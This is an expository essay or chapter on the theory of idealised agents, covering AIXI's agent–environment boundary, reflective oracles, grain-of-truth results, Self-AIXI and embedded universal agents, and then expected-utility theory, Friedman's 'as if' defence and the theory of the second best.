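In the exchange about the gas law, dxu claimed that AIXI has no hypothesis under which destroying its hardware would end its existence. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives a reason to doubt this. AIXI's mixture includes programs that stop producing percepts, for example because they enter an endless loop, so the probabilities AIXI gives to all the possible next percepts add up to less than 1. Because an agent that receives no further percepts takes no further actions, Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, that estimate is 0.03.

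They prove, using a definition of long-run value that proceeds one step at a time, that missing probability affects the agent's choices exactly as if it were the probability of entering a state where the reward is always 0. This 0 is a by-product of the mathematics and does not change when a designer adds a constant to all the other rewards.

Suppose an agent has three options. A safe life pays 0.5 per step. A risky action kills the agent at once half the time, and otherwise leads to a life that pays 0.9 per step. Jumping off a cliff is always fatal. The table shows the expected reward per step after the designer subtracts a constant from every reward:

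| Amount subtracted | Safe life | Risky action | Cliff | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 | Safe life |
| 0.6 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0 | Risky action |
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.05 | 0 | Cliff |

If the designer also subtracted the constant from the value of death, the safe life would always be best. Martin and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death when its rewards are between 0 and 1 and seeks death when they are negative. They suggest that negative rewards might serve as a safeguard, because an agent that became capable enough to destroy itself would do so, but they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous.

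One of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that simulates the room and stops when an anvil hits the robot. If this program has enough weight and the rewards are positive, AIXI will avoid the anvil, so dxu's claim is too strong.

A more serious problem is that AIXI treats its own survival as evidence that it is safe. Suppose it gives equal weight to two worlds that differ only in that one carries a 10 per cent chance of death at every step. Each time AIXI survives, it considers the safe world more likely. It estimates the chance of dying at the next step at 1.1 per cent after 20 steps and 0.05 per cent after 50. If it is in the dangerous world, the chance is still 10 per cent. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate shrinks towards zero in every computable environment, whatever the true risk. This applies only to the actions AIXI takes, so an AIXI that stays away from a cliff may always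 expect a jump to be fatal.

### Heat and other side channels

Wyeth also discusses a game by Nate Soares, a critic of AIXI from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. A box contains ten prizes. The agent can take one, or do a very long calculation that lets it crack the box open and take all ten. The box has a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. Soares argues that AIXI cannot handle this game because it does not model its choices as computed by hardware that longer calculations might heat.

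Wyeth thinks this is a poor example. If an approximation of AIXI controls which calculations its hardware runs, it will learn how they affect the thermometer. If it has no such control, he finds the game rather unfair, though the approximation can still learn to predict that it will heat up.

AIXItl cannot control how much it calculates, since it runs all its approved programs in every cycle, whatever it then decides to do. If that much calculation sets off the thermometer, AIXItl gets nothing, while a very short program that always takes one prize gets one. Even if the game is unfair to AIXItl, an engineer would still choose the short program for the robot. So Soares is right that AIXItl can fail here, but it fails because it cannot stop calculating, even if it predicts the result perfectly. The boundary between agent and environment is again the cause, because the heat comes from the calculation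 and not from the action.

In Wyeth's improved version of the game, overheating makes the hardware take unintended actions. AIXI then has the same problem as the robot in the radioactive rooms.

### A trade that AIXItl cannot make

Soares designed another game to make the failure as clear as possible. It takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid of robots, each controlled by its own small computer. Two robots, Rob and Omega, start in neighbouring squares. Rob carries cargo worth $1 and Omega carries cargo worth $100. After five steps, Rob scores the total value of what the robots in Rob's home square are holding.

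Omega is willing to swap cargo but wants proof that Rob will go through with the deal. It lacks the computing power to simulate a program as big as AIXItl, so it reads the first eight registers of Rob's memory. It agrees only if they plainly contain a program that will drop Rob's cargo on the next turn and do nothing else that turn.

A short fixed program can win the $100. Running it, Rob moves into Omega's square, shows Omega the right registers and drops the $1 on the third step, when Omega drops the $100. Rob then picks up the $100 and carries it home. AIXItl never gets the $100, however large it is and however often it plays, because it controls only the register that holds Rob's next command and cannot rearrange the others to suit Omega. An AIXI with unlimited computing power would fail for the same reason, so uncomputability is not the cause.

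One objection was that AIXItl could write the winning program if it ran outside Botworld and programmed Rob from there. Soares agreed and said this was his point, since any machine people build will be inside the world.

A reader of the argument proposed that engineers could avoid the problem by treating each output of AIXItl as a new program for Rob. They would save a backup of AIXItl, run the new program and then restore the backup. Omega inspects only eight registers, so the backup could be stored elsewhere. This may well work, and it shows that the failure depends on where the engineers draw the boundary between AIXItl and its environment. But they would have to know beforehand that the registers matter, and AIXItl still would not represent the loss of the backup as its own destruction.

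Another reader pointed out that the short program wins because its author knew the rules. An agent that could rewrite all its registers but knew nothing about its world would probably wreck itself before it learned to trade, whether or not it resembled AIXI.

The game shows that, among programs with the same limits on length and time, AIXItl is not always the best one to install in a machine. It doesn't show how often such situations arise. They may not be very rare, since a company that buys only from suppliers with audited software sets a similar condition.

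### Whether AIXItl can model itself

Dillon claimed that AIXItl could model itself. dxu disagreed, arguing in part that AIXItl assumes it is too large to fit in the universe. The main obstacle is time. A description of AIXItl can be short, because it only needs to state the procedure and the limits t and l. But each program that AIXItl considers has at most t steps to choose an action, while AIXItl takes about 2^l times as long (about 10³⁰ times if l is 100), so none of these programs can predict AIXItl's action by running it.

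A program could still contain a rough description of AIXItl's behaviour, or a shortcut that predicts its choices in simple cases. Dillon's claim is therefore true of approximate models. But AIXItl's definition does not connect such a model with the machine making the choices. AIXItl could predict that a particular computer will break down and, even if that computer is the one running AIXItl, plan its later actions as if it would keep working.

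This also limits how much reward AIXItl can get when somebody predicts it. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a robot running a well-trained AIXItl is stranded in a desert. A passing driver offers it a lift, worth 10 to the robot, but only if she predicts that it will pay her 1 on arrival. She has a copy of its program and a computer big enough to run it. After arriving, the robot would gain nothing by paying, so AIXItl would keep the money. The driver foresees this and leaves it behind, whereas a robot whose program always pays would get the lift and end up with 9.

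AIXI's mixture requires every percept to depend only on earlier actions, but here the lift, a percept, depends on the payment, a later action. If the driver revealed her decision only after the robot had paid or refused, AIXI could learn the simple rule that paying brings a lift.

No computer could run AIXI, so nobody in a computable world could predict it by running it. But a driver with a big enough computer could run AIXItl, a computable approximation of AIXI, so making the agent computable makes this failure more realistic.

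### A world with two AIXIs

The theorem that AIXI will learn to predict its environment assumes that the environment is computable. A world that contains a second AIXI is not computable, solely because AIXI itself is uncomputable, so the theorem does not guarantee that the two will learn to predict each other. They might still play well against each other. At noughts and crosses, for example, each might settle into a fixed pattern of perfect play, which a short program could predict.

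AIXItl does not entirely solve the problem. A second AIXItl with the same limits is computable, but no program that the first one considers can simulate it within the time limit. A larger AIXItl could include the smaller one among its programs, but the smaller one still could not simulate the larger. If the smaller one has l = 100 and t = 1,000,000, it takes about 10³⁶ steps per cycle, so the larger one needs a t at least that large.

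### Joint AIXI

An obvious remedy for the problems the boundary causes is to let AIXI predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth recalls once believing that he had solved the problem this way. He and Hutter later studied the resulting agent, *joint AIXI*, because other researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that it fails.

Joint AIXI uses Solomonoff's mixture to predict the whole history, including its own actions, so those actions become evidence. If a program predicts that high radiation will make the robot press the wrong switch, and the robot does so, that program gains weight. However, joint AIXI still plans as if it will control all its later actions.

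Solomonoff proved that the mixture learns to predict any history that comes from a computable source. Joint AIXI's history might not come from such a source, because no computer can do the calculation that determines its actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

One test of joint AIXI uses an extremely simple world, where the agent's action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. Ordinary AIXI handles this world whatever the actions are. If the copying program is 10 bits long, for example, ordinary AIXI always assigns the true series of percepts a probability of at least 1/1,024. Under joint AIXI, the probability of the whole series shrinks to zero for some series of actions.

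This does not mean that joint AIXI comes to expect the wrong percept. The proof relies on a theorem that Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) proved in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* about sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before. They note that the probability of the right bit stays above some fixed level but repeatedly falls clearly short of 1. If it were 0.9 on a hundred occasions, the probability of getting all hundred right would be about 1 in 38,000.

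The remaining probability goes to the hypothesis that no percept will come. To bring this about, the adversary needs a string of bits after which nearly all the weight belongs to programs that print nothing more. It sets a threshold, say 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and runs more and more programs. Whenever it finds that the programs that continue the string with a particular bit have a total weight above the threshold, it adds the opposite bit. Each addition rules out programs with a total weight above 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the string must stop growing. The programs that continue it then have a total weight of at most 2⁻⁹⁹.

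The string is easy to produce, however, because a program can follow the adversary's procedure if it contains the number 100, which takes about 14 bits. The program prints the string and then searches forever without printing anything else. Apart from a constant factor for the procedure, its weight is about 2⁻¹⁴, which is far more than 2⁻⁹⁹. Lattimore and colleagues join such strings together, using lower and lower thresholds, and repeat each bit to match the copying world. In Martin and colleagues' terms, joint AIXI then repeatedly expects to die before the next percept.

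A small change in the definition removes this problem. The *normalised* version of joint AIXI's mixture divides the probabilities of the possible next bits by their total, so that they sum to one. Wyeth and Hutter show that this version learns to predict every deterministic environment, whatever actions the adversary chooses, as long as the percepts continue.

Their proof uses the fact that a computer can check each percept in a deterministic environment. Any program that prints the true history followed by a wrong bit can therefore be cut off at its first mistake, which turns it into a program that prints one finite string and halts. Changing the last bit of that string to the right one makes little difference to its complexity. Lattimore and colleagues then use a theorem by four other mathematicians, which implies that programs that print the correct history and halt there have a vanishing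 share of the weight, compared with all programs that print it. The wrong bit's share vanishes too. (The adversary's program does not count as halting, because it goes on searching.)

Neither result shows how joint AIXI would behave in practice. In the copying world, the best policy is to always choose 1. An agent that did so would produce an endless sequence of ones, which is computable, so by Solomonoff's theorem joint AIXI would learn to predict it. Joint AIXI may never choose the adversary's actions, which are uncomputable and include many pointless zeros. The positive result does not establish how fast the normalised version learns, and nobody has extended it to environments with randomness. Ordinary AIXI has guarantees for both learning speed and random environments, so treating actions as part of the world weakens the known guarantees even when it works.

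### Whether more computing power helps

Even with unlimited computing power, the robot in the radioactive rooms would still lose an average of 5 per visit, and Rob would still not get the $100 from the trade with Omega. If these failures shrank with more computing power, as the gas law's errors shrink in a thinner gas, AIXI's defenders could treat it as the limit that real agents approach.

The heat problem may get worse as AIXItl's limit on program length rises. Each added bit doubles the number of programs it has to consider. If that also doubles the number it runs in each cycle, the same kind of chip will give off about twice as much heat. More efficient chips or a smaller program would help.

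When the difficulty is another agent, the result depends on which agent gets the extra computing power. A larger AIXItl can simulate a smaller one, but if both grow together, neither can simulate the other. Wyeth similarly argues that if we study embedded agents in general by letting computing power grow without limit, the answer may depend on how fast the agent's power grows compared with its environment's. He also warns that a computationally bounded universe can contain only bounded agents, so a theory of unbounded embedded agents risks being a "theory of nothing". He pursues one anyway because he thinks some problems, such as damage to an agent's program, have little to do with limits on computing.

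Better isolation reduces the errors that come from the boundary. Suppose engineers add shielding to the cleaning robot, so that radiation makes it press the wrong switch with probability p instead of half the time. Entering a room is then worth 10 − 30p. AIXI still values it at 10, which is only about 3 per cent too high when p is 1 per cent. Its decision to go in is correct as long as p is below 30 per cent, since staying outside earns 1. An engineer who can measure p can therefore tell when the boundary is a safe assumption for this robot and this job, whatever computer it runs on.

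## Agent models rebuilt to be part of their world

Shielding makes the cleaning robot safer without changing AIXI. Other researchers have changed AIXI's definition so that an agent can treat itself and its rivals as ordinary parts of the world. Their models need more computing power than any real machine could have. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) suggest in *Reflective Oracles* that such models are still useful, because they may show which of a real agent's problems come from limited computing power and which come from the lack of a clean boundary between the agent and the world.

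### Two players who predict each other

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If each runs the other's program to see what it will do, neither ever finishes, because the first is simulating the second, which is simulating the first, and so on. No other way of predicting the opponent could work for both players. If the first is going to play heads and the second predicts this, the second will play tails. But the first would predict that too, and play tails instead.

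Computer scientists sometimes imagine an *oracle*, a device that answers questions no program can answer. A halting oracle tells its user whether a given program will ever stop. It would let a player predict any ordinary program, but not another player with a halting oracle. Game theorists avoid this problem of players predicting each other by letting them choose at random, but they describe the players separately from the rest of the world. Fallenstein and colleagues object that physical players are no more special than rocks or clouds.

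A program can query a *reflective oracle* about whether another program outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, even if that program also queries the oracle. The oracle must return yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

This exception prevents contradictions. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, so the answer is wrong. Always answering no is also wrong, because the program then always outputs 1. Answering yes 60 per cent of the time fails too, because the program then outputs 1 only 40 per cent of the time, and the oracle should always have answered no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program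 outputs 1 half the time, which is the threshold at which random answers are acceptable. Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that one oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

In matching pennies, each player asks the oracle about a small program that outputs 1 with probability

(h − t + 1)/2

where h and t are the player's expected winnings in dollars from heads and tails. This is above 1/2 exactly when heads is better, so the player plays heads if the oracle answers yes and tails if it answers no. For the first player, the formula equals the chance that the second plays heads. For the second, it equals the chance that the first plays tails.

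Suppose the first player played heads 70 per cent of the time. The second player's program would then output 1 with probability 0.3, so the oracle would answer no and the second player would always play tails. The first player's program would then never output 1, so the first player would also always play tails, which contradicts the assumption of 70 per cent heads. The only consistent solution is for both to play heads half the time. The probability in each question then equals its threshold, so the oracle answers at random, and its answers make the players' choices random.

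This solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents built this way always play one, and that every Nash equilibrium of such a game corresponds to some reflective oracle.

### The grain-of-truth problem

Those players know the game and each other's programs, whereas an agent like AIXI has to learn from experience. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who learn about each other by weighing hypotheses in a repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium, under one condition. Each player must give some positive probability, a *grain of truth*, to the strategies the others actually use. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

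Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a small set of strategies for the prisoner's dilemma that contains a best response whatever weights a player gives the strategies. In this game, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Every strategy in the set cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. If we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the set no longer contains a best response for every choice of weights. An agent that reasons about a set of hypotheses usually has to be more powerful than all of them, as AIXI is more powerful than the computable environments it considers.

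An ordinary oracle does not close this gap. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that a stronger oracle makes the old mixture's predictions computable. But if the hypotheses then include programs that use the stronger oracle, the new mixture is uncomputable even with that oracle.

Leike and colleagues closed the gap with a reflective oracle. Their hypotheses are all the environments that a program with random bits and access to the oracle can simulate. Some of these programs may run for ever without producing a percept, and the oracle determines how to assign the missing probability. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs for ever. When asked whether the probability of 1 is above a given threshold, the oracle must answer yes for thresholds below 0.5 and no for thresholds above 0.7, but it can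 answer either way in between. An agent can query one threshold after another to find a probability for 1 between 0.5 and 0.7, and the rest goes to 0.

Once the oracle has filled these gaps, the mixture of all the environments is itself one of the environments. An agent with the oracle can also find the best policy by comparing actions as the players of matching pennies do, with the oracle breaking ties. This agent, *reflective AIXI*, is therefore well-specified even in a world that contains other agents like it.

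### Why reflective AIXI is easier to approximate

The reflective oracle deals with both difficulties that make standard AIXI hard to approximate, since it can randomise when two actions tie and it replaces missing percepts. Leike and colleagues also proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, so a computer can approximate reflective AIXI ever more closely, without the margin of error that Leike and Hutter had to allow for standard AIXI.

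Their procedure starts with one question to the oracle and adds another at each stage. At stage k, it runs the programs in the first k questions for k steps each. It then assigns each question a probability of answering yes, rounded to a multiple of 2^(−k), and looks for a set of probabilities that fits the programs' behaviour so far. If it cannot extend the earlier answers consistently, it revises them. It returns to each stage only finitely many times, so every answer eventually settles.

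However, nobody can tell from the output when an answer has settled. The search is also enormous, since just ten questions have about 10³⁰ possible sets of rounded answers. Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embedded agents, mainly because of this result. Leike and colleagues describe their own solution as purely theoretical.

With the gaps filled, reflective AIXI has no missing probability to stand for the chance of death, so it would have to represent death in another way, such as a state that gives 0 reward forever. It still plans as if it will take the best action at every later step. If it controlled the cleaning robot, it would therefore keep going back into the radioactive rooms.

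### What happens when such agents meet

A grain of truth does not guarantee good play if the agents must also learn the rules of the game. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two reflective agents play matching pennies without knowing which game it is. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two rounds in three. Either could win every round by adapting to the other, but each has a dogmatic prior that favours its own pattern, so neither tries anything else.

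Thompson sampling avoids this by making an agent explore enough to discover its mistake. If all the agents use it, the probability that a given agent is playing within any chosen margin of its best response approaches 1, even if they did not know the game's rules. This result covers only situations that arise in play, so the agents may still respond badly to moves that nobody makes.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), including Leike and Taylor, found that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution for the case Kalai and Lehrer had studied, where the players know the game. They supplied one in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the next round end up choosing almost at random, which is surprising because a player who maximises expected reward never needs to randomise.

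Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in 2001 that such results are almost impossible. Rational players randomise only when two actions have exactly equal value, and exact ties have probability zero after a small random change to the payoffs. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set of games is countable, so it excludes arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. The oracle also influences the mixture enough to make two values exactly equal. This answers the mathematical objection, but the result then depends on exact payoffs and on an oracle that can adjust beliefs to produce ties.

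It also relies on everybody using the same oracle. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Under some reflective oracles both drivers keep left, and under others both keep right, so two drivers using different oracles could collide. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that human players share an oracle, though they speculate that the assumption might suit members of a common culture.

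### Learning a rule that covers only part of the record

Joint AIXI can repeatedly fail to confidently predict a percept that just copies its last action. Kusum shows that a predictor with a reflective oracle does not have this problem, no matter what produces the actions.

The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that predicts each percept by the copying rule and uses the predictor's forecasts for the actions. This hypothesis is in the predictor's mixture because reflective hypotheses can use the predictor's forecasts. If describing it takes 10 bits, including a constant, then the sum of −ln P over all the copied percepts is at most 10 ln 2, or 6.9, where P is the probability the predictor assigned to the right percept. Each probability of 0.9 or less adds at least 0.105 to the sum, so the predictor can assign one that low at most 65 times, however long the record is.

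Kusum's results also cover rules that give only probabilities, or upper and lower limits on them. Wyeth and Hutter had doubted that the earlier repair of joint AIXI would extend to such rules. But Kusum's theorems are about prediction and do not show that an agent using these forecasts would choose well.

### Self-AIXI

Catt and colleagues proposed *Self-AIXI* in 2023. The agent has one mixture of possible environments and another of policies it might be following. It values each action by predicting what would happen if it took that action now and then behaved as its past actions suggest. It takes the action with the highest value, so it doesn't need to search for the best plan.

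This could help the cleaning robot. If it has pressed the wrong switch on half its recorded visits, Self-AIXI would expect the same in future and stay outside, whereas AIXI keeps going in. The usual proofs do not cover this case because they assume that the agent always carries out its chosen action.

The 2023 paper argued that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's, but Wyeth and colleagues found gaps in the proof. One was that the proof assumed Self-AIXI's own policy is among those it considers, without constructing a set of policies for which this holds. Wyeth and colleagues built such a set with a reflective oracle, but left open a second condition, on how the agent behaves in situations it does not normally reach. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) reports a proof, without such special conditions, that Self-AIXI eventually performs nearly as well as possible.

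That paper also introduces *AIQI*, an agent that does not model its environment. It predicts the reward that will follow each action over a fixed number of later steps, and usually picks the action with the highest predicted reward. It too can use a reflective oracle so that its hypotheses include the truth about its own behaviour. AIQI may perform worse than AIXI in one respect, because it does not necessarily learn to act well from a record of another policy's behaviour.

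Self-AIXI treats its policy and its environment as independent, so learning about its own behaviour gives it no information about how other agents behave, even if they run the same program.

### Agents that resemble one another

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a paper by researchers at Google and several universities, removes this independence. Each agent has beliefs about whole universes that include itself, its surroundings and any other agents. It predicts its own actions and percepts together, so its action can be evidence about what another agent will do.

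The paper's main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one agent. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If an agent thinks the other will make the same choice with probability s, then cooperating is worth 3s and defecting is worth 5 − 4s, so cooperating is better when s is above 5/7 (about 71 per cent). Between perfect copies, s is 1, so an agent gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

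This is *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. *Causal decision theory* instead recommends the action with the best effects. It treats the rival's choice as fixed whatever the agent does, so it always recommends defecting here. The players in *Reflective Oracles* follow causal decision theory, so replacing the agent's boundary does not settle which decision theory the agent should use.

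The paper also proves that an agent that prefers simple universes will always see some connection between its own policy and the rest of the world. One reason is that a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. Suppose an agent's program is 1,000 bits long and the instruction to use it twice takes 10 bits. An agent that knows its own program might initially assign a probability of very roughly one in a thousand to its rival being a copy. If the program had to be written out in full a second time, the probability would be about one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

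A one-in-a-thousand chance is still far too small by itself to make cooperation worthwhile, so the agent may have to learn that it is facing a copy. But if both copies start by defecting, what each observes also fits a rival that always defects, which is a very simple program. Each might then keep defecting because it never sees evidence that would distinguish a copy from such a rival.

The paper's result about long-run play allows for mistakes of this kind. If the agents' hypotheses include the true universe, their play approaches a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the others are. Those beliefs may be wrong about choices nobody makes. The paper uses reflective oracles to construct agents that meet the condition. The proofs fill 67 pages, and no chapter is about experiments.

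*From AGI to ASI* credits this framework with addressing AIXI's inability to consider itself as part of its world or to consider other AIXIs. That is fair for prediction, but an agent's ability to predict itself does not solve every problem that other agents' predictions cause. Suppose the robot in the desert meets the driver only once. After it arrives, it already knows that it got the lift, so paying would give it no new evidence about the lift. An evidential agent would therefore keep the money, and the driver, predicting this, would leave it behind as it would AIXItl.

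### An agent made only of bits

In 2012, before any of these models, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed several degrees of *space-time embedded intelligence*. In the most extreme version, the universe is a computation on a long tape of bits, and the agent is some of those bits. It has no protected channels for actions or percepts, and the rest of the computation can change or erase it.

Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of being embedded, but they are not convinced that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. They have a point, because an arbitrary string of bits need not learn, predict or choose anything. The model does suit one question that AIXI handles badly, namely what program to install in a machine. In the trade with Omega, the winning program was a pattern of bits in Rob's memory, where Omega could read it. But an engineer can know that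 some pattern is best without knowing how to find it in an unfamiliar world.

Vanessa Kosoy's *infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) adds a way to describe an agent without special input and output channels, in terms of which computations the physical world is running, including the agent's own.

### What each model removes and keeps

| Model | Idealisation removed | Idealisations that remain | Main result | Cost |
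|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players with a reflective oracle (2015) | Players as special objects outside the world | A shared oracle; known effects of every action | They play a Nash equilibrium | The oracle determines which equilibrium |
| Reflective AIXI (2016) | An agent too powerful for its own hypotheses | Unlimited computing; a shared oracle; full control of later actions | It is limit computable and has a grain of truth | No missing probability to represent death |
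| Self-AIXI (2023) | Certainty about its own later choices | Unlimited computing; a policy independent of the environment | Nearly optimal in the long run, if its hypotheses include its own policy | No search for the best plan |
| Embedded universal agents (2025) | Separate beliefs about self and world | Unlimited computing; a shared oracle | Play approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium | Agents may keep false beliefs about untried choices |
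| Space-time embedded intelligence (2012), extreme version | The whole boundary | A computable universe; no limit on the search for the best bits | A general framework more than a guarantee of performance | Too little structure to explain learning |

Theorems about the corrected agent models establish which behaviour is possible or what happens in the long run, but they rarely show how large an error the original assumption causes in a particular machine. By contrast, van der Waals's corrections to the gas law change the predicted pressure by an amount that engineers can measure.

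The assumption of unlimited computing is harder to remove from these models than the boundary between agent and environment. Wyeth and Hutter call it the main limitation of reflective AIXI and say that it leaves unclear how the agent would treat a chance to improve itself. The agent can already do any calculation its oracle allows without limits on time or memory, so it would gain nothing from a faster processor, which would be very useful to a real machine.

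## The perfectly rational chooser and its bounded replacements

Economists and philosophers use the perfectly rational chooser, an idealised agent that is older than AIXI and also has unlimited computing power. Other researchers have tried to replace it with agents that have to think with a real brain or computer.

The perfectly rational chooser gives each possible outcome a *utility*, a number that measures how good the outcome is for the chooser. The *expected utility* of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The chooser always takes the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose carrying an umbrella is worth 8 on a dry day and 6 on a wet one, and leaving it at home is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. If the chance of rain is 30 per cent, carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 7.4 and leaving it at home has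 an expected utility of 7, so the chooser carries it. If the chance of rain is below 25 per cent, the chooser leaves it at home.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anybody whose preferences satisfy four axioms chooses in this way. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) restates the axioms for gambles. *Completeness* means that the chooser can compare any two gambles. *Transitivity* means that somebody who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Continuity* means that if one gamble ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is equally good. *Independence* means that mixing two gambles with the same third one does not change which of the two the chooser prefers.

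People often break the last axiom. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered 72 people a choice between 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain and a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Of these people, 82 per cent took the certain sum. The researchers then removed a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 from both options, which left a 34 per cent chance of 2,400 against a 33 per cent chance of 2,500. This time 83 per cent chose the chance of 2,500. An expected-utility maximiser would make the same choice both times, so at least 65 per cent of these people were not maximising expected utility. Whether that counts against the theory depends on whether one is using it to predict choices or to judge them.

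### Friedman's "as if" defence

Many economists use the theory of rational choice to predict behaviour. In the 1940s and 1950s, critics pointed to surveys in which businesses did not seem to be trying to maximise their expected returns. Milton Friedman replied in 1953 that unrealistic assumptions do not matter if the predictions are good. A physicist could predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that the player solves the equations of motion, although no player does. He argued that economists can likewise treat firms as if they calculated the most profitable price.

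Mäki thinks Friedman's essay is confused but contains a better argument than the one it is famous for. Friedman also wrote that things behave "as if they occurred in a hypothetical and highly simplified world" containing only the important forces. On this reading, an economist who assumes profit maximisation makes the factual claim that other motives have too little effect to matter for the purpose at hand. This claim can be true of some firms and false of others, just as Galileo's law of falling bodies works for cannon balls but not for feathers.

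Friedman compared profit maximisation to the vacuum in Galileo's law. Mäki objects that profit maximisation corresponds instead to gravity, which makes the body fall, while the vacuum removes a disturbance. A physicist can ignore the air around a cannon ball because gravity really is pulling the ball down. Similarly, an economist can ignore a firm's other motives only if the profit motive, or something else with the same effect, is real.

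A model can also fit all the existing data for the wrong reason. Suppose a shop always charges 50 per cent more than it pays for its goods, and its sales are proportional to 1/price³. The most profitable price happens to be 50 per cent above cost too, so assuming that the shop maximises profit correctly predicts every price, however much its costs change. Then a rival closes, customers become less sensitive to price, and sales become proportional to 1/price². The most profitable price is now twice the cost, but the shop still adds 50 per cent, so the predicted price is a third too high.

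The philosopher Daniel Hausman made this point in 1992 by comparing a theory to a used car. A test drive shows how the car runs today, but a sensible buyer also looks under the bonnet, because the state of the engine helps predict how the car will run next year. Friedman's partial answer was that firms that miss the most profitable policy tend to go out of business. In the example, though, the shop's rule costs it only 11 per cent of its possible profit, so it could survive for years while the economist's predictions stayed wrong.

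The perfectly rational chooser can still be useful when it predicts badly. The sociologist Max Weber used it as a benchmark. He worked out what fully rational people would have done, then looked for the errors and emotions that explained why people acted differently. Mäki observes that the explanation then comes from the factors the model left out.

### A standard that nobody meets

Philosophers and decision analysts often use expected utility as a norm. Kahneman and Tversky's results do not refute that norm, just as 17 × 24 is still 408 even if most of a class gets it wrong.

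A stronger objection relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can". Nobody can work out the consequences of every option, or make thousands of beliefs fit the laws of probability exactly, so it seems false that anybody ought to.

Jennifer Carr defended ideal standards in 2022 by arguing that the meaning of "ought" depends on what the speaker holds fixed. On this view, a chess teacher who holds fixed only the position on the board can tell a beginner, "You ought to have sacrificed the queen". The teacher can also say, without contradiction, that the beginner was right not to try it, given how far ahead a beginner can see. Mark Colyvan, by contrast, argued in 2013 that many so-called norms of rationality are idealisations that theorists adopt for convenience, like the assumption that water cannot be compressed. If he is right, calling them norms does not justify them, and they need the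 same sort of justification as other idealisations.

Carr's reply defends the ideal as a standard for grading choices. It helps less with making them, because knowing which choice is perfect does not tell a limited agent which of its available choices is best. Trying to get as close to the ideal as possible does not always work.

### When getting closer makes things worse

Suppose a commuter believes that her train leaves at 8:50 and that the walk to the station takes 20 minutes. The train really leaves at 9:00, and the walk takes 30 minutes. She leaves home at 8:30 and arrives at 9:00, just in time. If she learns the correct departure time but still misjudges the walk, she will leave at 8:40 and miss the train. Her beliefs are now closer to the truth, but she is worse off because her two errors no longer cancel. The ideal gas law has a similar pair of errors at the Boyle temperature. Economists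 study the general problem in the *theory of the second best*. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for the best result, meeting more of the others may make the result worse.

In her 2019 book *Unsettled Thoughts*, Julia Staffel argued that limited thinkers can still benefit from approximating ideal rationality if they do it in the right way. A small example shows why the way matters. A forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.5. These should add up to 1, so the forecaster is incoherent, and a bookmaker who sold her both bets at those prices would make a certain profit. We can score her accuracy by squaring the difference between each probability and what happens (1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not) and adding the squares. Lower scores are better. The last column assumes that the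 true chance of rain is 50 per cent:

| Rain | No rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.58 |

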